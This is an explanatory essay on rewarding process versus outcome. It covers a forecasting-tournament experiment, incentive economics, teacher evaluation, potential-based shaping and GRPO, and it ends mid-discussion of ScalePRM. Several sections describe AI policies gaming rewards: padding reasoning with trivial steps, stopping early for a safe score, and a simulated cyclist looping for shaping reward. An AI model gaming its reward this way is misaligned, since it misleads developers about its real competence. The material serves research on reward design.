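The raters also gave the process and hybrid groups higher marks for usefulness, by 0.17 and 0.14 points on the five-point scale. In a supplementary analysis of more than 100,000 ratings, these differences shrank to 0.01 and 0.05 points when the researchers adjusted for the length of the comments and the number of course concepts the writers said they had used. The higher marks were therefore largely traceable to longer comments that drew on more of the taught concepts.

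The process score probably led forecasters to add both useful detail and padding, though the experiment can't show how much of each. Forecasters who knew that raters would judge their reasoning had an obvious motive to write more of it. But pure padding would not have helped readers, and these comments changed more forecasts with the same average benefit. A longer explanation has more room for evidence that the reader hasn't seen. More accurate forecasters also tended to write comments with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.27 in the supplementary analysis), so the raters were responding to something besides length.

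### A good predictor can be a poor target

The process group had the strongest incentive to use the course's concepts, yet it was the least accurate. This is surprising because the researchers had scored it on practices that were associated with better forecasts in earlier years. During the experiment, too, people who reported using more of the concepts were more accurate, by about the same amount in all three groups.

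An invented example shows how both facts can be true. Suppose that pupils who borrow more library books get better marks, partly because being keen on their subjects makes some pupils both borrow books and study hard. If a school rewards borrowing, the other pupils have a reason to borrow but don't become keen. Some pupils will also start borrowing books they don't intend to read, so the number of loans becomes a worse sign of how much they read. Reading may still be useful despite both problems.

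The process score could reward activity that did little to improve accuracy, and forecasters could exploit it deliberately. A person fascinated by Ukraine will click on more news stories and probably forecast better, but some of her advantage comes from what she already knows. A person who clicks on stories because diligence earns points may learn much less from them. The forecasters did not know the exact formula, which would have made deliberate exploitation harder, but they could easily have guessed that an evaluator interested in method would approve of links and frequent updates.

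The behaviours in the process score had predicted accuracy among people who were trying to be accurate. When the score became the only target, forecasters were less accurate than those rewarded directly for accuracy. When accuracy counted for half, individual forecasters were as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone. These results don't show that process measures are bad for accuracy in general. But anyone who wants to use one as a target needs to test what happens when people or policies start working for the score, even if, like some developers of process reward models, they have shown that its scores predict correct answers.

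### Too little exploration, or a bad process score?

Chang and colleagues attribute the result mainly to exploration. In their view, the process group kept to the guidelines because these were easy to defend, while people held accountable for results experimented and gradually learned what worked. They cite a 1999 flight-simulation experiment in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed. They also suggest that monitoring people's thinking makes them self-conscious, which can hurt their performance.

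The growing gap fits this account, since experimenting takes time to produce results. *Taking the Blinders Off*, a conference paper on managers who made forecasts and investment decisions, offers some independent support for part of it. Process accountability narrowed the managers' focus and made them more easily influenced by how information was presented. Reminding them of the task's broader purpose reduced the problem and seems to have made their forecasting more thorough and longer-term. If the same thing happened in the tournament, the accuracy half of the hybrid score may have worked partly as a reminder of what the guidelines were for.

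But Chang and colleagues did not measure exploration, such as how many strategies people tried or how readily they dropped one that failed. In the lemonade-stand experiment in *What I do or how I do it*, students held accountable for process explored more, but they had no approved method, whereas the forecasters had just spent 90 minutes learning one. The explanation is therefore plausible for this tournament, though it would apply only where people know what their evaluators consider good practice.

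Another, simpler explanation for the growing gap is that the outcome and hybrid groups received accuracy scores throughout the year and the process group did not. A forecaster who regularly says 90 per cent when she should say 70 will discover the habit sooner if she gets a score three times a month. Members of the process group knew how the questions turned out, but would have had to work out their own scores. If this is right, we would expect the process group to fall steadily behind and individual members of the hybrid group to keep up, and both happened. The experiment cannot separate the effect of receiving an accuracy score from the effect of being judged on it.

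The process score may also have been poor. For example, it counted forecasts, but a count doesn't show whether a forecaster moved from 40 per cent to 35 after reading the news or from 40 to 90 on a rumour. Atanasov (2020), a later study of how people in the four-year tournament updated their beliefs, treats the number of updates, their size and the tendency to repeat the previous forecast as separate habits.

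Chang and colleagues also included a group who were held accountable for accuracy but had not taken the course. This group's pooled score was 0.269, slightly better than the trained outcome group's 0.277, though the difference was not significant. If learning the guidelines made no detectable difference to pooled accuracy that year, there was no strong reason to expect that rewarding people for following them would help much.

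The researchers reply that the course had improved accuracy in experiments in earlier years, and that their process measures had a better record than those most organisations use. Both points are fair. Employers rarely test their lists of best practices, so a process score that fails after three years of preparation is a warning to anyone whose own score was prepared less carefully. The researchers also acknowledge that they had only one chance to design each regime, and that more detailed feedback on each guideline might have helped the process group.

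The hybrid group was judged on the same process score as the process group, at half the weight. If working for that score had seriously damaged forecasters' judgment, the hybrid group should have shown about half the damage, with a Brier score roughly 0.02 worse than the outcome group's by the end of the year. The two groups were level, although the estimate is not precise enough to rule out a gap of that size. This is some evidence that the process group suffered more from having no accuracy score to learn from and nothing to gain by being right than from working for a process score. The result also fits the explanation based on exploration, since a hybrid forecaster has a reason to abandon a guideline that keeps giving bad forecasts.

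An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by giving some process-accountable forecasters regular accuracy scores that did not count towards their evaluation. The likely cause would be the missing information if these forecasters kept up with the outcome group, and the incentive if they still fell behind.

### Doubts about the experiment

Random assignment makes comparisons between the three main regimes fairly trustworthy, but dropout rates differed. About 85 per cent of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 81 per cent of the hybrid group and 80 per cent of the process group, perhaps because writing explanations for evaluators was tiresome. The uneven dropout made the groups less alike at the end than at the beginning, and its effect on accuracy depends on whether the people who left were good forecasters.

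The process group's letter, as reprinted by the researchers, is also inconsistent. In the opening paragraph, the researchers tell forecasters that they will be judged on "the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)", but they then describe the process score and promise to name the highest scorers "Super Process Analysts" at the end of the season. Somebody may have copied the sentence from the outcome group's letter by mistake when preparing the supplement. If the process group did receive it, some members may have thought that accuracy counted, which would have made their regime more like the hybrid. That would probably have made the measured gap too small, although the sentence could also have confused people and made their forecasts worse.

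The comparison with no accountability is much weaker. People who answered for neither method nor accuracy had a pooled score of 0.41, against 0.28 for people who answered for accuracy. But the researchers recruited the unaccountable group separately, through press coverage of the tournament, set fewer entry requirements, and gave its members no training or feedback. They also contradict themselves about how they assigned people. They say in their methods that they randomly divided the people recruited this way between no accountability and outcome accountability, but caution in their results that assignment to the unaccountable group was not random. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the difference, given how well untrained forecasters did under outcome accountability, but the lack of feedback could explain a good deal of it. Chang and colleagues estimate that outcome accountability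 improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did, but this estimate deserves little weight because it uses the unaccountable group as its baseline.

Lead researcher Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), reports a series of studies on tasks that involve a lot of chance or strong political feelings. Holding people accountable generally did not improve their performance on these tasks and sometimes made it worse, although certain types of accountability helped in some settings. World politics involves plenty of chance and strong feelings, so the large benefit of accountability in the tournament may not be typical.

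Forecasting is also unusual work. The more than 130 questions had clear answers within months, which gave people many chances to learn from their results. A diplomat or hospital planner may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, and even then may not know what would have happened otherwise, so outcome accountability should be less useful to them. The researchers suggest that process accountability may work best where coordination matters most or where good practice leads more reliably to good results.

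Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment or results from a second forecasting tournament with a hybrid group, so the finding that people can answer for both method and accuracy without becoming less accurate depends on one group of 622 people in one year. IARPA launched a follow-up in 2017 called the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes as a contest between three research groups, but the name does not refer to hybrid accountability.

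Those forecasters also worked under only one weighting. Chang and colleagues weighted process and accuracy equally all year because they had no reason to favour either. They gave hybrid forecasters both scores but describe no formula for combining them, so each person may have interpreted "equal" differently when deciding whether to spend time improving a forecast or its explanation. The researchers think the right ratio depends on the people, the task, and how reliably good method leads to good results. A smaller weight on process might have kept most of the gain in persuasion and closed the small gap in pooled accuracy, or it might have led forecasters to stop putting effort into their explanations.

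## Why reward two signals, and how should they be weighted?

Economists who study pay have worked out when a second measure is worth using and how much it should count. Much of their answer depends on workers being risk-averse. A policy is not risk-averse, so step rewards need a different justification.

### When a second measure is worth having

An employer who cannot watch a worker has to judge the worker's effort by results, which also depend on luck. If the worker's pay depends heavily on results, she has a strong reason to work hard but bears a lot of risk. A fixed salary removes the risk, but also most of her reason to work hard. In *Moral hazard and observability*, the economist Bengt Holmström (1979) asked when a further measure, such as a supervisor's report, would allow a better contract.

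His answer, now called the informativeness principle, is that a further measure has value if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort that her results do not already carry. Let e be her effort, y her output and m the further measure. The measure is worthless when the probability of seeing y and m together splits up like this:

p(y, m | e) = p(y | e) × p(m | y)

The last term does not contain e, so once the employer knows the output, the worker's effort does not affect the likely values of the further measure. Whenever effort does affect those values even then, some contract that uses both measures makes both the employer and the worker better off.

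Suppose, for example, that a driver's care affects her chance of having an accident but not how bad it is. Her insurer should then charge her a fixed amount for having an accident and pay for the remaining damage, because the size of the damage gives no further information about her care. A measure of luck can also be useful. In Holmström's example, a repairman is paid according to how long a machine keeps running, and he should get more if the part that failed was outside his control.

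Any informative measure helps, however noisy. If the employer attaches a small bonus to it, the gain in effort is proportional to the bonus, but the cost of the added risk is proportional to the bonus squared. A small enough bonus is therefore always worth paying. Holmström concludes that even the most casual supervision can benefit both employer and worker.

The principle doesn't establish how large the benefit is. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gain from a more precise measure can fall towards zero as the incentive problem weakens. Holmström assumes that the measure costs nothing and that the employer can use any form of contract. He warns that an informative measure may not help an employer who considers only simple contracts, such as linear ones. He also assumes that the worker is risk-averse, because an employer can avoid the incentive problem if the worker doesn't mind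 risk.

### Paying for the wrong part of a job

In Holmström's 1979 model, the worker has only one task, and doing more of it is better. Most jobs have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Pay therefore affects what people work on as well as how hard they work.

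Holmström and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for the worker's attention. In the extreme case, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure part of the job perfectly. An employer who wants more of a hard-to-measure task can reward it directly, with whatever poor measure exists, or reduce the reward for competing tasks. A fixed wage is less useful to an AI developer, because a policy learns nothing from a reward that never varies.

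A measure can also count activity that has no value. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a worker whose measured performance is the sum of two activities, only one of which the employer wants. The stronger the incentive, the more the employer pays for worthless performance. He compares this to Wells Fargo, an American bank that gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell extra products to existing customers. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

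### A worked example

This invented example uses Holmström and Milgrom's method. A worker chooses how much useful effort e and padding g to put in, at a total cost to her of (e² + g²)/2. Her output y is e plus noise with a variance of 4. The process measure m is e + g plus separate noise with a variance of 1, so it is less noisy than output but counts padding as work. The employer values only e. As in the earlier wage formula, pay is w = s + by + cm, where s is a fixed salary, b is the weight on output and c is the weight on process.

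The worker increases each activity until one more unit would cost her as much as it earns. Useful effort raises both measures, so she chooses e = b + c. Padding raises only the process measure, so she chooses g = c.

She also dislikes risk. In this model, variable pay is worth less to her than its average by r/2 times its variance, where r is her risk aversion, here set to 1. The variance of her pay is 4b² + c². The salary only divides the gains between her and the employer, so the best weights are those that make the total gain as large as possible:

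total = e − (e² + g²)/2 − (4b² + c²)/2

Suppose first that padding is impossible, so g = 0. Substituting e = b + c and setting the derivatives with respect to b and c to zero gives

1 − (b + c) = 4b

1 − (b + c) = c

The left-hand sides are equal, so c = 4b. Putting that into the first equation gives 1 − 5b = 4b, so b = 1/9 and c = 4/9. The process measure gets four times the weight because its noise has a quarter of the variance. A statistician would use the same proportions to combine two noisy measurements of the same thing.

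If padding is possible, g = c, and the total loses a further c²/2. The first equation stays the same, but the second becomes

1 − (b + c) = 2c

Now c = 2b, so 1 − 3b = 4b, which gives b = 1/7 and c = 2/7. The process measure keeps a substantial weight even though the employer knows she is partly paying for padding.

Finally, suppose that padding is possible but the worker does not mind risk, so r = 0. The terms for risk disappear, leaving

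1 − (b + c) = 0

1 − (b + c) = c

These give c = 0 and b = 1. The worker keeps everything she produces and pays the employer a fixed fee, like a taxi driver who rents a cab and keeps the fares. If padding were impossible, any two weights that added up to 1 would work equally well, so the process measure would be harmless but unnecessary.

The table compares these contracts with the best contract that uses output alone. The process weight λ is c/b.

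| Case | b | c | λ | Useful effort | Padding | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only, r = 1 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Both, no padding, r = 1 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Both, padding possible, r = 1 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Both, padding possible, r = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Even with padding, using the process measure roughly doubles the total gain for a risk-averse worker. It lets the employer give her stronger incentives without making her pay depend as much on luck.

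When padding is possible, the best process weight for a worker with risk aversion r is λ = 4r/(1 + r). Equal weights, like the tournament's, would be best only if r were 1/3. The best weight also depends on how easy padding is. If padding took the worker a quarter as much effort, the best λ at r = 1 would fall from 2 to 0.8. So no ratio of process to outcome is correct in general, and an employer can only guess at the right one if she doesn't know how noisy her measures are or how easily people can pad.

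### When it hurts to see the work

In the worked example, a process measure does harm only by rewarding padding. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) describes a different danger, which exists even if nobody can pad. The paper distinguishes information about what an expert did from information about the consequences. The experts in Prat's model want to seem capable, and their pay cannot depend directly on results.

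Suppose a manager asks an analyst whether there will be a coup, and that coups happen half the time. An able analyst's impression is always right when a coup is coming, but only half the time when none is. A weak analyst's impression is right half the time in either case. Half of all analysts are able, and nobody, including the analyst herself, knows which kind she is. The coup example is invented, but the probabilities are Prat's.

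If the manager learns only whether the forecast was right, the analyst does best by following her impression. She is then right three quarters of the time when a coup is coming and half the time when one is not, which makes her right 5/8 of the time overall.

Now suppose the manager also sees which forecast she made. If analysts followed their impressions, the manager would draw these conclusions:

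| Forecast | What happened | Chance that the analyst is able |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | Coup | 2/3 |
| Coup | No coup | 1/2 |
| No coup | Coup | 0 |
| No coup | No coup | 1/2 |

Forecasting a coup never makes the analyst look worse than forecasting no coup, and sometimes makes her look better, so she forecasts one regardless of what she thinks. Her success rate falls to 50%, and the manager no longer learns anything about her ability.

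This happens only when one answer is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able analysts also recognised quiet periods at least three quarters of the time, analysts could go on forecasting honestly while the manager watched. Seeing their forecasts would then help her tell who was able.

Prat also shows that observing actions is safer when consequences are observed too, because only the fear of being wrong deters an analyst from giving the impressive answer. This supports hybrid accountability over pure process accountability. It also fits the tournament's results for individual forecasters, although they were working for scores and not mainly for a reputation.

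The real-world evidence is weaker. Prat cites a 1992 comparison in which pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds. Pension fund investors discuss strategy with the managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The lower returns are consistent with his theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

Prat's mechanism does not apply directly to a policy, which has no reputation to protect. But a process reward model that has learned which steps usually appear in good solutions could have a similar effect. It may give a low score to a sound but unusual step, and the policy would then learn to avoid such steps. An outcome reward would counteract this whenever the unusual step led to a right answer.

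### A policy needs no insurance

Most reinforcement learning aims to raise the average reward. A policy that scores 0.6 on every attempt has the same average as one that scores 1 on 60 per cent of attempts and 0 on the rest, so training for average reward favours neither. A worker, by contrast, might pay a good deal for a salary as steady as the first. Adding random noise to the rewards does not change their averages.

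The table row with r = 0 is therefore the closest to training, and its best process weight is zero. The main reason for paying people partly by process is to protect them from bad luck, and this reason doesn't apply in training. Padding is still a problem, and may be a bigger one, because a language model can produce extra reasoning steps very easily. A step reward therefore needs some other justification.

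A step reward might be justified because it reduces noise in the learning signal. Training estimates the average reward from a limited number of rollouts, so luck slows learning even though it doesn't change what the policy should learn. In the worked example, the average of four output scores has a variance of 1, the same as a single process score. A developer could get the same precision by running four times as many rollouts, without rewarding padding. Whether a step reward is worthwhile depends partly on which option costs less. Extra data reduces noise but not bias, so a process reward model that consistently overrates long explanations will keep overrating them however many rollouts are run.

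A step reward can also show which step mattered. Suppose a step raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 60 per cent. A developer who sees only final answers would need roughly 200 rollouts with the step and 200 without it to measure the difference to within about five percentage points. With a good process reward model, the developer could identify the step's value from a single rollout. The advantage should be largest in long tasks, where each step has a small effect on the result and rollouts take a lot of compute.

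The remaining reason to reward process as well as outcome is that the process score measures something valuable that the outcome test misses. A program can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain. In the tournament, the Brier score did not measure how much a forecaster's explanations helped other people. Holmström and Milgrom point out that incentive problems can remain even when nobody is risk-averse, if the employer cannot observe the full value of the work well enough to pay for it.

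The worked example can include this. Suppose the employer also values clarity, h, which costs the worker h²/2, and that the process measure picks up e + g + h while output still reflects only e. With no risk aversion, the worker chooses e = b + c, g = c and h = c, and the total becomes

total = (b + c) + c − (b + c)²/2 − c²

The best weights are now b = 1/2 and c = 1/2. The process measure previously had no weight, and it now has half, even though padding is as easy as before and there is still no risk to insure against. This is the most lasting reason to score a policy's process, because neither more rollouts nor a less noisy answer checker would train the policy to be clear.

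### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A step reward meant only to help the policy learn should not change which policy is best. In a well-known early failure, a simulated cyclist that received extra reward for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that prevents this.

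The developer first gives every state of the task a number Φ, called its potential. For a language model, the state is the task plus the text so far, and Φ might be a guess at the probability that the solution will succeed. The reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy earns the change in potential, so a step that makes the position worse costs it as much as a step back in the other direction would earn.

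When γ = 1, the step rewards for a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the developer sets the potential of every finished attempt to zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on the task and not on what the policy does. All policies lose the same amount, so the best one remains the best. The terms in the discounted sum cancel in the same way when γ is smaller.

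For example, suppose an attempt has potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and finally 0. Its step rewards are +0.3, −0.2, +0.5 and −0.8, which add up to −0.2. Any other attempt at the same problem also gets a total of −0.2. Ten lines of padding that leave the potential at 0.5 get zero reward.

A developer who adds these rewards to the outcome reward and gives the total to GRPO will see no effect, because subtracting the group average removes the −0.2. The rewards help only if the training program credits each step separately, giving it all the reward that comes after it. With γ = 1, the credit for a step is the final outcome minus the potential just before the step. A step therefore earns a lot of credit when the attempt succeeds from a hopeless position, but little when success was already nearly certain. Steps that follow a fatal mistake get little blame, because the attempt was already expected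 to fail.

Ordinary scores from a judge or process reward model lack this guarantee because they reward the quality of each step, not the change in potential. If a judge gives every sound step 0.8 and the program adds up the scores, a five-step solution gets 4 and a twenty-step solution gets 16. Averaging removes the bonus for length, but adding easy steps can still raise the score. Two difficult steps that score 0.5 each average 0.5, and adding eight trivial steps that score 1 raises the average to 0.9.

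*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows how hard it is to avoid such problems by choosing the scores carefully. It calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. When the policy can be any rule for choosing actions, including random ones, a substitute is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Adding a potential-based reward to the true reward is safe because it leaves that ranking unchanged. More pairs are unhackable when the set of possible policies is limited, but a developer would need to know which policies training could reach.

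A developer can use a process reward model's scores as a potential by rewarding the change in its estimate from one step to the next. In theory, this leaves the best policy unchanged even if the estimates are bad. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning methods, such rewards have the same effect as changing the learner's initial guesses about how valuable its actions are. This gives some intuition for why the best policy stays the same, since experience can correct wrong initial guesses.

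The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, so a misleading potential can still slow training or leave it stuck with a worse policy. The 1999 proof also assumes a fixed potential, which is not the case if the developer keeps retraining the process reward model. *Reward Shaping*, a set of online notes, credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending the result to changing potentials in 2012. The notes add that the proof that no other form is safe relies on strong assumptions about the task, so some other step reward may be harmless in a particular task.

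The practical benefit may also be modest. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a humanoid robot learned only slightly faster with potential-based rewards than with standard ones. But the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to scale, which helps anyone who must choose λ without a theory of what it should be.

Potential-based rewards are safe because they don't change which policy is best, but for the same reason they can't teach new values. They can reduce noise and show which steps mattered, but they can't train a policy to write clear code if the outcome reward doesn't depend on clarity. A developer who wants clarity has to change which policy is best, and therefore accept some risk of padding.

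### The step reward hidden in outcome-only training

Outcome rewards already provide some information about steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, GRPO with outcome rewards alone is equivalent to training with a particular step reward.

The argument depends on rollouts that begin with the same words. Suppose three rollouts in a group share an opening and then diverge. GRPO gives each rollout its own advantage and applies it to every token in that rollout, so the shared opening is adjusted three times. Because the opening's words and their probabilities are identical in all three, this has the same effect as applying the average of the three advantages three times. GRPO therefore scores the opening as a step, using the average result of the rollouts that contain it. This average is a rough estimate of how likely the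 opening is to lead to success, which many process reward models are also trained to predict.

The proof requires every token in the group to have equal weight, whereas the original GRPO gave every rollout equal weight. It also requires that the policy be updated only once per batch of rollouts. Unless some rollouts begin with the same tokens, the hidden step reward is just the outcome reward.

Sullivan and Koller checked this last condition by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With six attempts per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings. With 36 attempts per group, all 1,100 groups had some. Overlap is easy to find by this measure, since two solutions that both begin "First, we" count as overlapping. More usefully, they also found that the shared portion grew considerably during training as the model's attempts became more alike.

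They suggest that these results cast doubt on the need to adapt GRPO to explicit step rewards. That seems too strong, because the hidden step reward contains no information beyond the final results. Once an attempt diverges from all the others, every remaining token gets the same credit, so a brilliant step after that point is rewarded the same as a pointless one. An accurate explicit step score can distinguish between them.

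The hidden step reward also has a flaw. In one of their examples, six attempts earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.42. The best attempt shares its opening with the two that earned nothing, so that opening averages only 0.33 and has an advantage of −0.22. Training makes the opening less likely even though it led to the best result, and applies the penalty three times, once for each attempt that contains it. An opening that does well is also rewarded once for each attempt that contains it, which makes the policy less likely to try anything else.

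Sullivan and Koller's remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. Their λ stands for a set of rollouts, not the process weight. They tested it on two small models, each with two training settings, and it beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. In the setting with the largest gain, average accuracy was 56 per cent with λ-GRPO and 48 per cent with ordinary GRPO. But the same model had scored 52 per cent before training, so ordinary GRPO had made it worse, and the margins of error on some benchmarks were about nine percentage points either way. The experiment is stronger evidence that the flaw matters than that outcome rewards make explicit step rewards unnecessary.

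## What happens when process and outcome scores are added together?

The simplest way to judge both method and result is to score each, multiply the scores by fixed weights and add them up. Many American states began rating teachers this way in the early 2010s, and some AI developers now train policies this way. Since a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other, the effect of adding them depends largely on which is easier to raise.

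### Rating teachers by their lessons and their pupils' progress

The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, which studied nearly 3,000 volunteer teachers, criticised the old American system of rating teachers, under which 98 per cent were "satisfactory". According to slides published by INVALSI (2012), the Italian schools-testing institute, a federal competition called Race to the Top offered money to states that would sort teachers into several categories and make pupils' progress "a significant factor" in the rating. By October 2012, 32 states and the District of Columbia had revised their systems.

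In a typical new teacher evaluation system, an observer scores lessons against a written standard, which gives the process score. The outcome score is often "value added", the gap between pupils' test results and the results expected from their earlier scores. If a class was expected to average 60 and averages 64, the teacher's value added is 4 points.

The process score can also be biased. A lesson with well-prepared pupils tends to look better than an equally skilful lesson with struggling ones. Brookings' *Evaluating Teachers with Classroom Observations* recommends adjusting observation scores for the makeup of the class, as value-added scores already are. Without that adjustment, the total includes the bias.

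The MET project's 2013 brief, *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching*, compared several ways of weighting test gains, observations and pupil surveys. For middle school English teachers, the weighting that best predicted gains on the state test put about four fifths of the weight on past gains and almost none on observation. But it also produced the least stable ratings from year to year, while equal weights produced much steadier ones. The technical paper behind the brief, *MET Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching Research Paper*, found that the best weights depend strongly on the result being predicted, and that the best predictor usually puts most of its weight on the measure of that same result. Education Week (2013) reported the conclusion that basing more than half of an evaluation on test scores seemed to compromise it.

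These comparisons measure prediction. The teachers were volunteers whose pay did not depend on the result, so the project could not show how they would behave if it did. This matters because, in the forecasting tournament, behaviours that had predicted accuracy in earlier years worked poorly as targets.

The official weights can also differ from each score's actual effect on the total. Suppose observation and value added each count for half, on a scale from 1 to 4. Observers give nearly everyone about 3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while value-added scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. If the two scores are unrelated, value added accounts for 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent, of the variation in the total, so the ranking of teachers depends almost entirely on test results.

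Generous observers have the opposite effect on who passes. If the pass mark is an average of 2.5, a teacher who gets the usual 3 for observation needs only a 2 for value added. The process score hardly distinguishes between teachers, but it makes up for a poor outcome score.

In *Revisiting the Widget Effect* (2017), Kraft and Gilmour collected teacher ratings from 24 states that had reformed their evaluation systems. In most of them, schools still rated fewer than 1 per cent of teachers unsatisfactory.

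### One city and a national average

Washington's public schools introduced IMPACT, one of the toughest new systems, in 2009. In 2010–11, for teachers whose pupils took the relevant state tests, the teacher's own value added made up 50 per cent of the rating and observations made up 35 per cent. This is a process weight of 0.7 in the general formula for a combined reward. The rest of the rating came from the school's value added and the teacher's contribution to school life. Most teachers had no value-added score, and observations made up 75 per cent of their rating.

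Education First (2015) describes pay raises and bonuses for teachers rated highly effective for several years, and dismissal for those rated ineffective after support and training. Teachers rated "minimally effective", the next category up, also lost their jobs if they got the same rating two years in a row.

In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, Dee and Wyckoff (2015) estimated the effects of these consequences with a regression discontinuity design, which compares teachers who scored just below a cut-off between categories with those who scored just above it. The two groups are probably much alike, but only the first faces dismissal, so if they then behave differently, the threat is the likely cause.

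The threat of dismissal raised the share of low-rated teachers who chose to leave by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' scores. Among teachers at the top of the scale, the prospect of a large pay increase improved performance by 0.24 standard deviations.

Dee and Wyckoff measured performance by the next year's IMPACT score, so some of the gain could have come from teachers learning to please observers. Evidence on pupils makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gain. In a 2017 study of the same system, Adnot, Dee, Katz and Wyckoff found that when low-performing teachers left, the affected pupils' achievement rose by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. Replacing teachers may therefore have mattered as much as motivating them.

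Neither study tests the hybrid formula. Teachers on both sides of a cut-off worked under the same formula, so the comparison isolates the effect of the stakes. Washington might have done as well with observations alone, since most of its teachers were already scored mainly on observations.

The national results were much less encouraging. States introduced their reforms in different years, so *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) could compare changes in pupils' results in states that had started with changes in states that had not. On average, it found no effect on achievement, with estimates precise enough to rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations. It also found no effect on high-school graduation or college enrolment, and little sign that more rigorous evaluation systems did better.

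The local policy could have worked even though the national study found no average effect, partly because the two results measure different things. Dee and Wyckoff's 0.27 is in standard deviations of teachers' scores and applies only to teachers near a cut-off. As an illustration, suppose that raising teaching quality by one standard deviation raises pupil achievement by 0.15 standard deviations, and that the threat affects 15 per cent of teachers. The pupils of a threatened teacher would then gain about 0.04 standard deviations, but the average gain across all pupils would be about 0.006, too small for the national study to detect.

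Most states also did less than Washington. Where almost no teachers get low ratings, few are under threat. Bleiberg and colleagues cite political opposition, the decentralised American school system and schools' limited capacity to carry out the reforms. They add that most places did not raise pay to compensate teachers for less secure and less satisfying jobs. Washington offered large raises, and a city that can attract good applicants gains more when weak teachers leave. The national result is therefore strong evidence that the formula alone achieves little, but weaker evidence against Washington's whole package.

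### How padding changes a score

In AI training, the process score usually combines the scores for individual steps, and each way of combining them encourages a different kind of reward hacking.

Suppose a solution has five steps and four are correct, so its average step score is 0.8. If the policy adds five trivial steps, such as restating the question or writing that 2 + 2 = 4, nine of the ten steps are correct and the average rises to 0.9, but the mistake is still there and the answer is no better. The policy can score even higher, 1.0, by writing one safe step and stopping.

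Adding up the step scores instead removes the reward for stopping early, but the policy then gains a full point for every trivial step.

Another option is to score a solution by its worst step. Padding it with extra steps then doesn't raise the score, but a solution consisting of a single safe step still gets full marks.

| Solution | Average | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one wrong | 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
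| The same with five trivial steps added | 0.9 | 9 | 0 |
| One safe step and no answer | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding an outcome score to the process score reduces the incentive to stop early, but doesn't always remove it. Suppose the reward is 0.4 times the average step score, plus 0.6 for a right answer. An honest attempt with an average step score of 0.8 earns 0.92 if the answer is right and 0.32 if it is wrong. Stopping without an answer after one safe step that scores 1 earns 0.40. Stopping early therefore has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of success is below about 13 per cent. The combined reward thus favours giving up on problems that are too hard for the policy, which are the ones where it has most to learn.

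Liu and colleagues describe two fixes for rewards that add up step scores. One caps the total process reward a policy can accumulate. The other rewards the change in score from one step to the next. This is close to potential-based rewards, which do not change which policy is best.

### A 40 per cent weight on steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this formula in *ScalePRM*. They trained a process reward model that assesses each step in writing, marks it right or wrong, and then judges the whole solution. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

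In one design, the reward was 0.4 times the share of steps marked correct plus 0.6 times the verdict. This gives a process weight of 0.67, which happens to be close to the 0.7 in Washington's formula for teachers with value-added scores. A solution also had to contain exactly one properly formatted answer to earn any reward, so a model couldn't earn reward by stopping after a single step without answering.

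This weighted sum did worst of the four designs tested. Using the verdict alone gave an average accuracy of 41.1 per cent across MATH-500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems) and two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. Training on known correct answers gave 38 per cent.

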